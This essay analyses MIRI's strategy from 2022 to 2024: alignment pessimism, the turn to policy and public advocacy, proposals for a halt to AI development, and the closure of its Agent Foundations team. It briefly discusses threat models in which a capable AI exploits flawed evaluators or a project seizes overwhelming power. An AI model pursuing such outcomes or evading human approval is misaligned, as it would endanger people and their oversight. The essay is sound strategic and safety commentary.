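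Language models have therefore made one of MIRI's problems easier, but by less than a conversation with one might suggest. A model may judge ordinary cases reliably and still fail when a much more capable system searches for outcomes that the model would approve of but people wouldn't. Yudkowsky made the same argument about human raters.

How much more hopeful MIRI should have become depends on how pessimistic it had been about each of the two problems, specifying human values and instilling them. Someone who had given each an independent 10% chance of success would have put the chance of solving both at 1%. Raising the first figure to 80% would raise the total to 8%. Someone who had been confident about specifying values all along would hardly change their estimate. MIRI said it had been confident about this all along, but it had not published estimates of this kind, so nobody can check.

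### A hard problem or a neglected one

MIRI often claimed both that alignment is very hard and that hardly anyone was working on the hard part. Either claim could be true without the other. A neglected problem can turn out to be easy once good researchers try it, and thousands of people can work on the right part of a hard problem without solving it.

Soares relied more on the second claim. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he attributed his pessimism to neglect of the central problems, not to extreme technical difficulty. He added that people who don't believe a hard problem exists are sure to avoid tackling it. In July 2022 he followed this with *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which reviewed a variety of other people's proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the sharp left turn. He also mentioned some proposals he found promising.

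Yudkowsky was more scathing. He thought most people in AI safety chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and then publish a paper. He also thought nobody could reliably tell real progress from fake, so a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". The criticism applies to MIRI too, since it is unclear why its leaders could recognize progress from inside a private program if the field couldn't.

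Christiano agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties and that researchers tended to work on whatever was most tractable. But he thought that "AGI Ruin" did not engage with the most serious proposals. Yudkowsky had presented his list as a document nobody else could have written. Christiano answered that his organization, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report describing at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's. At least one other group was therefore thinking about the key difficulties, even if MIRI doubted its solutions.

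The difference between the two claims mattered again in the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. One reader took the book to claim that no alignment plan works even on paper. Another thought the title was literally true only if "current techniques" meant the plans that AI companies intend to follow. On that reading, a workable method might already exist, and the danger would come from companies not using it.

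Researchers need more time if alignment is hard, but if they are neglecting it, more time may achieve little until their priorities improve. In 2022, MIRI was mainly trying to change those priorities. Bensinger said he would like to see hundreds of people try hundreds of different approaches, including long shots, as long as each would really help if it worked. He still thought trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do, even though Yudkowsky and Soares had no direction they wanted to pursue themselves.

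### Why MIRI did not turn to advocacy

MIRI's pessimism about alignment was a reason to look for ways to delay AGI. To justify campaigning for a delay, MIRI also had to believe that governments might agree to one and that its own efforts could make this more likely, but in 2021 and 2022 it believed neither. MIRI later explained that the difficulties of an enforceable international agreement had seemed so obvious that, until 2023, it had much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI, even though no one had made much progress.

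Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the most powerful groups all held back, he wrote, they would only gain time. The one exception he allowed was completely halting both hardware and software progress worldwide. In "Death with Dignity", he had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

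This is a good argument against relying on a few careful companies but a poor one against regulation. If one company's restraint is useless because its rivals carry on, everyone needs the same rule at the same time. Yudkowsky's exception amounts to such a rule, and to dismiss it he also had to believe that governments would almost certainly never adopt or enforce it.

Christiano made the most telling objection. Yudkowsky's pivotal uses mostly had an AI project gain overwhelming power and then do something fairly limited with it, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that other countries would rightly see such a project as a threat to their existence, and that building the AI would, in Yudkowsky's view, almost certainly kill everyone. He argued that preferring this route to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about how governments behave,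 and he didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about them to justify it. He wrote that a successful policy would be historically unusual but still seemed much more likely than survival did on Yudkowsky's estimates.

MIRI could have reason to work for a treaty even if it thought one unlikely. If it gave alignment a 1% chance and a treaty a 3% chance, and could increase either's odds by the same proportion, it would do more good by working on the treaty. Yudkowsky's measure of dignity, the log odds of survival, leads to the same result because it counts any increase in those odds, whether from research or policy. But MIRI would have had to compare two very small probabilities after working on alignment for twenty years and hardly trying to influence governments.

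Low expectations of governments were reasonable at the time, and Christiano shared many of them. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. He also expected that companies could sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affected the scientific one less. If he was right, people who understood the danger had more reason to work on institutions.

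MIRI had already begun to shift toward communication. It published the 2021 conversations and the essays of 2022 partly because it had come to think that candid discussion would improve humanity's chances, and Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares now had fewer better things to do with their time. Yudkowsky had also stopped trying not to panic people, writing in April 2022 that he had tried this for a while and it hadn't worked particularly well. But MIRI was still writing for people who already followed the subject, and most of the essays appeared on specialist forums.

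Staying out of politics was therefore consistent with MIRI's beliefs, but it depended mainly on the belief that governments and the public would not respond, for which MIRI had little direct evidence. MIRI could easily have tested that belief by publishing a few articles for a general audience or meeting with officials, at a time when its two leading thinkers had no research they wanted to pursue.

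## The turn to policy and public communication, 2023 to January 2024

As of 2022, MIRI had hardly tried to persuade governments or the public because it expected so little of them. In 2023 it tried, and people listened more than it had expected. By January 2024, its leaders thought policy and communication would probably take priority over research from then on.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

MIRI began calling for a halt to AGI development before it had much hope of one. In a comment under MIRI's October 2023 leadership announcement, a staff member recalled that in spring 2022, other people had started arguing publicly against building AGI. MIRI had joined them by late December, mostly on principle and "for lack of any better ideas". Its optimism about policy mostly came later, in 2023.

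In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Interest in the interview led readers to post a *Full Transcript* and the hosts to record a second session. According to the *Transcript* of that session, one host asked Yudkowsky about a line the host attributed to someone at MIRI: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

At the end of March, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for far too little, as he explained in a TIME article published on March 29, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, about sixty times the six months in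 the letter.

He proposed the following instead:

- Nobody starts a new large training run anywhere in the world, for an indefinite period, and governments and militaries get no exemption.
- Governments shut down the large clusters of GPUs and track every GPU sold.
- They cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms improve.
- If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, the members are willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

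The proposal addresses the spread of GPUs and the steady improvement of algorithms, the two obstacles to a halt that Yudkowsky had named in "AGI Ruin". If the computing power needed to train an equally capable system halved each year, a fixed cap on computing power would let developers build stronger systems every year. Governments would have to halve the cap annually to keep capabilities from advancing.

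The airstrikes drew the most criticism. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky wrote that every law ultimately rests on force and that he had wanted to be honest about what his proposal would entail. He denied proposing a nuclear first strike, saying he meant that the allies should be willing to bomb a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that striking a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

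Readers argued over this on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One compared the proposal to how countries might respond to a state that openly built biological weapons, and expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first. Another observed that Israel had nuclear weapons and Iraq did not, which makes the precedent a poor guide to bombing a nuclear power. A third thought the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of catastrophe but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the risk below 20%.

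That last reader identified much of the disagreement. The case for a treaty is strong even at a 20% risk of extinction, but the case for risking nuclear war to enforce it depends on being far more pessimistic than most experts. A MIRI staff member who had helped edit the article later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake, because MIRI had not anticipated how people would take it.

Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal. He wrote on March 31 that he still expected everyone to die. The article does mention "a tiny flash of hope", because friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause human extinction, they said maybe we shouldn't build it.

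### The evidence MIRI cited

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI listed several developments that had changed its mind. The first was the arrival of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and its successor, GPT-4. Both were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and they made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. AlphaGo had moved MIRI in the same direction in 2017.

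The second was that the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications team, reported in MIRI's newsletter that the article also prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing.

Page views show that people were curious about the article, but not whether they agreed with it. To find out more, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum sent it to four friends with no connection to AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' worry seriously and favored slowing down drastically. Another found the danger intuitive and wanted safeguards, but thought the article was overwrought and skipped steps in its argument. The sample is too small and informal to generalize from, though the reactions fit what MIRI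 was hearing.

In October 2023, one of MIRI's staff wrote that MIRI had been wrong because it was used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had given their reactions too much weight. This is plausible, since people who build AI for a living have reasons to resist the idea that they should stop, and most other people don't. Anyone could also now try GPT-4, so AGI no longer sounded like distant science fiction.

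The third development was that more experts took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. Hundreds of scientists and public figures, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made the subject respectable, but it included no call to halt AI development, and the three companies went on building more capable systems.

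### The Senate forum

On December 6, 2023, MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to speak about "doomsday scenarios" at a US Senate forum, the eighth in a series on AI that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held with three colleagues. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that humanity was nowhere near solving alignment and that doing so might take generations.

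Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips away from countries outside the coalition. He also recommended some smaller steps that Congress could take first:

- Create an office with the power to license the most advanced AI development.
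- Require companies to test their systems for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute, which could stop a project in an emergency.
- Keep a registry of advanced AI chips, with their location, owner and use.
- Fund research into how inspectors could tell whether someone is using a computing cluster to develop AI.

According to MIRI, Schumer opened the event by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", or probability that AI would lead to catastrophe. The question is not in his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). There, he worried about what would happen if other countries did not adopt the same limits. He also said that in most applications AI was less inherently dangerous than nuclear power or bioengineering.

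Others at the forum disagreed with Bourgon. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, treated "AI doomerism" as a danger itself, because it offered little or no data and could lead to regulation that stifles innovation. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that, according to attendees, the panelists were clearly divided over how large the risks were. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, called for guardrails and said the federal government should help alignment research move quickly, but he did not propose a halt.

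MIRI wrote that at the beginning of the year it would not have predicted this level of interest. But the senators' interest in the risk did not mean they accepted MIRI's remedy. Schumer's conclusion was nearly the opposite of MIRI's, since he wanted faster alignment research and MIRI thought such research would probably not finish in time. The forum took place after MIRI had changed its strategy, so it may have confirmed the decision but cannot have caused it.

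### New leaders and a poll on AGI

In October 2023, MIRI announced that research was no longer its top priority and that Bourgon had replaced Soares as its senior leader. It had begun trying the new leadership arrangement in February and made it official in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Lisa Thiergart joined to manage research, and Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, to manage communications.

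Soares said the change largely formalized existing practice, because Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for years. He added that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Growing awareness of AI had opened some up, he said, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue them. Bourgon said that Soares and Yudkowsky's open despair had been hard on the organization.

The three men also disagreed about which research was promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund what he chose. MIRI had about $20 million in reserve that October, thanks partly to large cryptocurrency donations in 2021, so it didn't need a more popular cause to stay open.

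That fall, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they expected AGI to be. The median answer was 9 and the mean was 14.6. One person said 52, which raised the mean considerably. MIRI did not say how many people answered, but if ten did, the other nine would have averaged about 10.4.

A median of 9 years means that half the respondents expected AGI by about 2032. In 2017, MIRI's researchers had jointly estimated a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, but MIRI's timelines had clearly become shorter. The poll came too late to explain the change of strategy, though MIRI had believed for some time that AGI might come soon.

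If alignment could take generations and AGI is nine years away, research will almost certainly not finish first. Nine years is also a short time to negotiate and enforce a worldwide halt, so shorter timelines make both plans look worse. But a halt, if governments managed one, would give researchers more time.

### The January 2024 update

In its strategy update, MIRI explained that it had changed priorities because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because "the moderate success of our communications efforts" had given it more hope for such efforts. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

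MIRI set itself three objectives. In policy, it wanted to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from malicious or careless actors. In communications, it wanted to explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective. It would also continue research, including work on alignment and work to support the other two objectives.

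If governments weren't willing to stop AI development yet, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. MIRI's policy work could be useful even if nobody agreed to a halt soon, because governments might become willing after an AI disaster that fell short of extinction, and they could act faster if the groundwork already existed.

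### A comparison with invented numbers

The two changes of belief don't support the new strategy equally well. Alignment research without a halt has a chance R of succeeding in time. Seeking a halt has a chance H × U of succeeding, where H is the chance that governments enforce a halt and U is the chance that people then use the extra time well enough to reach a good outcome. The numbers in this table are invented.

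| | R | H | U | H × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Less hope in research | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| More hope in governments as well | 1% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| The same, but people use the time badly | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

In the second row, R has fallen by four fifths, but research is still the better bet because a halt is no more likely than before. Falling hope in research could justify the switch by itself only if R fell below 0.4%, and MIRI would then be moving from one nearly hopeless plan to another. In the third row, a halt becomes the better plan because governments seem more willing to act. The events of 2023 therefore matter so much to MIRI's argument because it had already lost most of its hope in research by 2022 and had not turned to policy.

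The last row shows how much depends on U, which MIRI discussed less than the other two. If research looks worse only because AGI is coming sooner, a halt would solve that problem without any change in U. But extra time would help less if most researchers kept avoiding the core difficulties, as MIRI thought they were.

In a footnote to the update, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They thought humanity should first use the halt to find ways to make people smarter, for example by "uploading" human minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people. One commenter thought that enhancement would take decades to generations. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is right, those children would have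 to grow up before they could do any research, so the halt would have to last a couple of decades.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different case for a low U. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, with poor results. The essay names MIRI as a leader of the field in this period, which it treats as a kind of pause. It predicts that another pause would go just as badly, because progress in alignment and in capabilities is almost inseparable.

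This worry is reasonable, and MIRI's own record supports some of it. But after a halt in 2024, unlike in 2019, researchers would have had GPT-4 and similar models to study, provided the rules let them keep enough computing power to run experiments. Yudkowsky's plan to shut down the large clusters might have made such experiments difficult. Bourgon's plan, which would put the most advanced chips in a few monitored centers, leaves more room for them.

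### What MIRI's own work could add

MIRI wasn't deciding for the whole world. It was deciding where to put its own staff and money, so what mattered most was how far its work could change these probabilities. The overall chance of a good outcome is roughly

H × U + (1 − H) × R.

If MIRI's advocacy raises H by a small amount ΔH, this chance rises by ΔH × (U − R), because the chance is U with a halt and R without one. If its research raises R by ΔR, this chance rises by (1 − H) × ΔR.

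With the invented numbers from the third row, if a few years of advocacy by MIRI raised H from 5% to 5.1%, the chance of a good outcome would rise by 0.1 × 0.39, or about 0.04 percentage points. If MIRI spent the same years on research and raised R from 1% to 1.05%, the chance would rise by 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05 points. MIRI should then do research, even though a halt is twice as promising overall. If its advocacy could raise H to 5.2% instead, the gain would be about 0.08 points, and MIRI should switch to advocacy.

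Nobody could estimate precisely how much research or public communication would help, but MIRI had some evidence about both. Its main research program had failed, and Soares and Yudkowsky had found no new approach they had much hope in. Meanwhile, one article and a few interviews had reached a huge audience at very little cost. This is probably the best argument for the switch. Because it concerns only MIRI's own work, it would hold even if other groups still had good reason to do alignment research.

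The evidence about advocacy was much less direct, however. ChatGPT, Hinton, Bengio and the open letter were all changing public opinion at the same time, so MIRI couldn't tell how much of the change it had caused. It also knew only that people had paid attention, and several further steps would be needed to reach an enforceable agreement between the United States and China.

MIRI could also have spent its money in other ways consistent with its beliefs. Some readers asked why it didn't fund work on human enhancement, since its two leading thinkers wanted smarter people to solve alignment. One commenter replied that MIRI should probably encourage others to do this work rather than do it directly. That may be right, but MIRI did not publicly explain how it had compared the two options.

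### The reversal on outreach

In 2018, Soares argued that MIRI should leave outreach to others because most people concerned about AGI were already doing it and MIRI was better at research. His argument was mainly about persuading scientists, so the new strategy doesn't flatly contradict it.

Both reasons had also become weaker. MIRI was no longer getting good results from research, and although many people were now talking about AI risk, few wanted a worldwide halt. One reader wrote in October 2023 that, until recently, virtually nobody had been making MIRI's case to policymakers. An extra year of MIRI's time could therefore do more good than if MIRI were repeating what everyone else was saying.

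The reversal also had a cause that Soares did not mention in 2018. A staff member said in October 2023 that MIRI had long avoided talking too much about how powerful AI could become, for fear that excited people would build it faster. By 2023, AI was attracting so much money and attention that silence could no longer help. This is a sound reason to change course, because the harm MIRI feared had already happened without its involvement. But the staff member knew about the earlier attitude only secondhand, because it dated from before they joined.

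MIRI's argument from comparative advantage is harder to reconcile with the new strategy. Soares had thought that clearer concepts would make the case for AI risk more persuasive. Five years later, a staff member wrote that what MIRI now had to communicate was "nowhere near the research frontier". Reporters asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI, and answering them didn't require a research background. If the staff member was right, MIRI didn't have to wait for better theory before speaking to the public, but its expertise in that theory was no reason to expect it to communicate better than others.

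MIRI had some advantages in public communication, since Yudkowsky was already well known and the organization had been warning about the problem for twenty years. It had fewer for direct work with policymakers, which one of its staff described in October as "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". US law also limits how much a charity such as MIRI may spend on lobbying. MIRI planned to rely partly on groups with more freedom to campaign, and was already advising the Center for AI Policy. This division of labor was sensible, but it left much of MIRI's effect on governments dependent on other organizations.

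### The dissent in the update

One person at MIRI, identified only as Lisa, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the update. She is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, who is thanked by her full name in the update. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to effective regulation through communication and policy in the short term, but she thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for empirical work.

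She wanted much of that research to support regulation. For example, nobody knew how to write safety standards based on sound measurements, and she thought working this out should be a priority for at least the next year or two. She also thought it was more important to give scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies stronger technical arguments, backed by experiments if possible, than to give the public philosophical ones. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation.

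Thiergart's objection is about what MIRI's own work could add, so the changes in public opinion don't resolve it. Even if governments have become more receptive, MIRI might still help most by telling them what to measure. MIRI partly took her advice. By spring 2024, it was hiring for a new team to work on the technical side of regulation, and Thiergart was one of the team's first two members. But the team was meant to support MIRI's policy work, whereas she had also questioned how much effort MIRI should put into reaching the public.

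### Fewer researchers and little influence

Other critics thought MIRI had given up on research too early. One commenter on the update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. The commenter thought alignment might look just as hopeless until someone found the right concepts, which could happen suddenly. The commenter therefore wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried about the growing push toward policy.

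The commenter makes a good argument against treating MIRI's failure as proof that alignment is unachievable. The argument is less convincing as advice to MIRI, which had spent twenty years on its own approach and had little reason to expect the same people to come up with a new one. Funding independent researchers might have served the commenter's purpose better.

Another critic thought MIRI was overconfident about how hard alignment is, as it had once been overconfident that it could solve the problem quickly. He put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at around 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify something like a pause. He worried that if MIRI campaigned on near-certain doom and turned out to be wrong, people would stop listening to anyone who wanted a pause. One of MIRI's defenders in the thread replied that they favored government intervention largely because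 they thought alignment research would not finish in time. The critic's position seems easier to defend, since it gives governments a reason to act even if they reject MIRI's most disputed estimate.

Some readers doubted that public concern would change what governments did. One of them, commenting on the leadership announcement, pointed out that AI matters for military strength and for the balance of power between the United States and China. He wasn't sure that public opposition to nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s would have had much effect, and thought it might only have driven the work underground. This is a serious problem for MIRI's plan, which allows no exception for militaries. MIRI replied that a halt would be in every government's interest once they all understood the danger, but it had no evidence yet that any major government understood it.

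By September 2026, the idea had at least reached Congress. LessWrong's *AI Development Pause* lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Passing a bill is much harder than introducing one, and getting other countries to agree is harder still. The listing doesn't connect the bill to MIRI.

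MIRI's pessimism could also drive researchers away. One commenter thought its "giving up" had demoralized young people who might otherwise have solved the alignment problem. Another replied that discouraging them would be good if the problem couldn't be solved, and that people should pursue approaches they believe in rather than trick others into trying ones they don't. He had found MIRI's loss of hope demoralizing too, but planned to keep working.

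He is right about honesty, but the harm can still be large. With the same invented numbers, advocacy that raised H from 5% to 5.1% would do more harm than good if it also discouraged enough researchers to lower R from 1% to 0.95%. MIRI's leaders might answer that R was practically zero already, so there was little to lose. But having fewer researchers would also lower U, because someone has to use the time that a halt would provide. People who leave alignment because it seems hopeless may not be available when governments give them twenty years to work on it.

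## The end of the Agent Foundations team, June 2024

In January 2024, MIRI still planned to do alignment research alongside its new work on policy and communication. Five months later, it announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave. The team had continued the mathematical research on idealized agents that was MIRI's main work before 2017, and it had outlasted the private program by more than three years.

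### The announcement

In its June newsletter, MIRI wrote that Scott Garrabrant and others would continue their work as independent researchers from the end of the month. The others, whom it didn't name, included Abram Demski, who had written *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI capabilities advanced, they came to doubt that this kind of work would yield significant results in time, and turned to other priorities.

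MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team by giving it a new focus or by making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. As sponsor, MIRI would have received donations made specifically for the team and handled its administration, so the team wouldn't have had to found its own charity. MIRI rejected both options and said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

Lisa Thiergart had suggested something like the first option in January, in her dissent from MIRI's strategy update. She wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. It isn't obvious that theorems about idealized agents would help anyone write safety standards for language models, and the researchers may not have wanted to try.

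OpenAI's alignment team, Superalignment, had just disbanded after its leaders left. In the same newsletter, MIRI called this "extremely concerning" as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took safety. OpenAI was still building the systems that Superalignment had hoped to make safe. MIRI wanted nobody to build them, so the end of its own team was a different case, though the two items look awkward side by side.

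### The promise of January

In January, MIRI had written that it was "continuing our alignment research programs and expanding the research team", partly to explain its results better and partly to explore new ideas. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that it was supporting various technical research programs. According to Demski, the decision about the team took up much of his research time in the first half of the year, so MIRI was probably already discussing it in April.

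MIRI had stated the belief behind the closure in its January update, which said it was increasingly pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave the field more time. But the reason MIRI gave in June was rapid progress in AI over "recent years", which its leaders already knew about when they made the promise. That progress explains why they might close the team at some point, but not why they did so five months after announcing an expansion.

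MIRI's budget system may explain more about why the team ended. Since 2023, Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon had each had a budget for research he believed in, so a team needed at least one of them to believe in it. The two who had sponsored the Agent Foundations team no longer did. MIRI was hiring people to work on regulation, which could fulfill its general promise to expand research. But it did not keep its promise to continue its alignment programs, at least for the oldest of them.

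### Whether MIRI was short of money

Lack of money is one possible reason for the team's closure. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects MIRI's tax returns, shows income of $25.6 million in 2021 and less than $2 million in each of the next three years. MIRI spent between $5.3 million and $6.9 million a year from 2021 to 2024. Its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) therefore fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024.

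The audited accounts also show what the money was for. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. Total spending includes management and fundraising.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Total spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
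| 2022 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 12.4 |

At the start of 2024, MIRI had enough money to keep spending at its 2023 rate for about two years and nine months. Donors had restricted the use of $9.0 million of this, but the remaining $10.8 million in financial assets would have lasted a year and a half. In its December update, MIRI (2024) said it had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but dropped the idea because it had just over two years of reserves and did not urgently need more. A member of its communications team told a reader that much of MIRI's energy that year had gone into hiring, building new teams and moving to a larger office.

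Keeping the team would not have changed MIRI's finances much. Garrabrant cost MIRI about $207,000 in 2023, according to its tax returns. If the team had five people (an assumed number) at $200,000 each, it would have cost $1 million a year and made MIRI's reserves run out three or four months sooner. Closing it may not have saved anything in 2024. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports about $820,000 in pay and other compensation for Garrabrant and Demski, who worked there for only half of that year. The size of that sum suggests that MIRI paid them something when they left.

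Money still mattered, because anything MIRI spent on agent foundations left less for the new teams. MIRI was spending several times what it took in, and it didn't know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would pay for advocacy. But outreach spending rose sharply while research spending fell sharply, and by 2025 MIRI was spending more in total than before the closure. It was therefore reallocating money rather than running out of it. Fiscal sponsorship would also have let other people pay for the team, so money doesn't explain why MIRI rejected that option.

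### Demski's account

Demski described the closure more bluntly than MIRI had. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on August 8, 2024, he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month. After the months spent on the decision, he had lost more time to applying for grants and jobs, and he still had no funding. He had opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, but he didn't expect it to become his main income.

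People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski to continue roughly what he was doing. His main program, which he calls Tiling Agents, studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve particular properties, such as the ones that make it safe. He also describes it as the study of when one intelligence can trust another. A system that builds a successor smarter than itself can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust it. People who use advanced AI are in the same position, and Demski wanted his results to apply to them too.

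He had also changed his mind about secrecy, or at least grown tired of it. He still thought some work should stay private, mainly work on dangerous capabilities. But secret research had left him somewhat burned out, and he found it hard to see how it could do any good. He wrote that people at MIRI had always assumed a good enough discovery would lead to something, but it was unclear to him what. He believed that secrecy slowed research considerably by removing feedback, and he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

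This is the impression of one researcher who had just lost his job. But MIRI's original case for secrecy also rested on researchers' impressions, and Demski was drawing on several years of experience, while Soares in 2018 was relying mostly on hopes. Demski's complaint also fits the 2018 policy, which set no test for when a result was ready to release. He planned to write more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and to hold some of his research calls in public.

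### An independent home

One reader of MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter against the closure but never published it. The letter argued that agent foundations research might turn out to be critical, and that it should be ready in case there is a period when AI systems can speed up alignment research, because someone would have to know by then what to ask them.

After talking with the team, the reader decided that it would be healthier for the researchers to have their own institution, where they could raise money, set their agendas and control their budget, "rather than being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". The reader had spent a few weeks helping them look for a fiscal sponsor and expected this to succeed for most of them, though the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. An umbrella organization for individual researchers seemed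 the most likely first step. Another commenter thought they shouldn't try too hard to agree on an agenda, since each might do better by following the direction that looked most promising.

Separation also let MIRI take more controversial positions without tying the research to them, and let the researchers apply to funders who disliked MIRI's politics. This may be part of why MIRI didn't want to be their fiscal sponsor, since sponsorship would have kept MIRI's name on their work.

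I find nothing wrong with the argument for independence, but it depends on the researchers finding money and someone to do the paperwork.

In August, Demski had not yet secured any funding. One commenter advised him to apply through Manifund, a funding platform, so that American donors' gifts would be tax-deductible. If MIRI had sponsored him, those gifts would have been deductible from the first day.

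### The alignment research that remained

In a reply under the newsletter, Rob Bensinger said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more kinds of it in future. In December, MIRI again said that it supported "some AI alignment research efforts", but like Bensinger, it did not name any.

MIRI's financial records suggest that it supported little alignment research after the team ended. Its 2024 tax return described its research program entirely as technical work in support of AI governance. The return also lists a research grant of $119,058, without naming the recipient, and the 2025 accounts show no grants to others. MIRI's own staff may still have done some alignment work. Benya Fallenstein, whose ideas had contributed to the 2017 research directions, was still on the payroll as a research fellow in 2024.

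One reader asked whether MIRI needed another new name, since it now wanted to ban most research into machine intelligence. In the notes to its 2025 accounts, MIRI still says it pursues its mission by studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

### Research during a halt

The same reader raised the main objection to the closure. They understood why agent foundations no longer fitted MIRI's focus, but argued that a pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time. They asked why an organization that wants a pause would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for the research it thinks humanity will need.

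Bensinger answered by sorting possible projects by whether they are alignment work and whether they are valuable with a pause or without one. He said that MIRI mainly wanted to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, in case someone had a better idea. It was open to all four kinds of project if they were promising and suited MIRI, or were unlikely to happen anywhere else. MIRI's leaders as a group didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, though Bensinger himself thought the world was better off with the research than without it.

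His distinction is useful, but it exposes a gap in MIRI's announcement. Being too slow to finish before AGI counts against research only if there is no pause. With more time, slow, basic research would probably become more valuable. In the notation used earlier, the announcement was about R, the chance that research succeeds without a halt, while the objection was about U, the chance that people use a halt well. Another commenter asked Bensinger what alignment work MIRI would consider valuable in either case, and how high it was setting the bar, but nobody answered in the thread.

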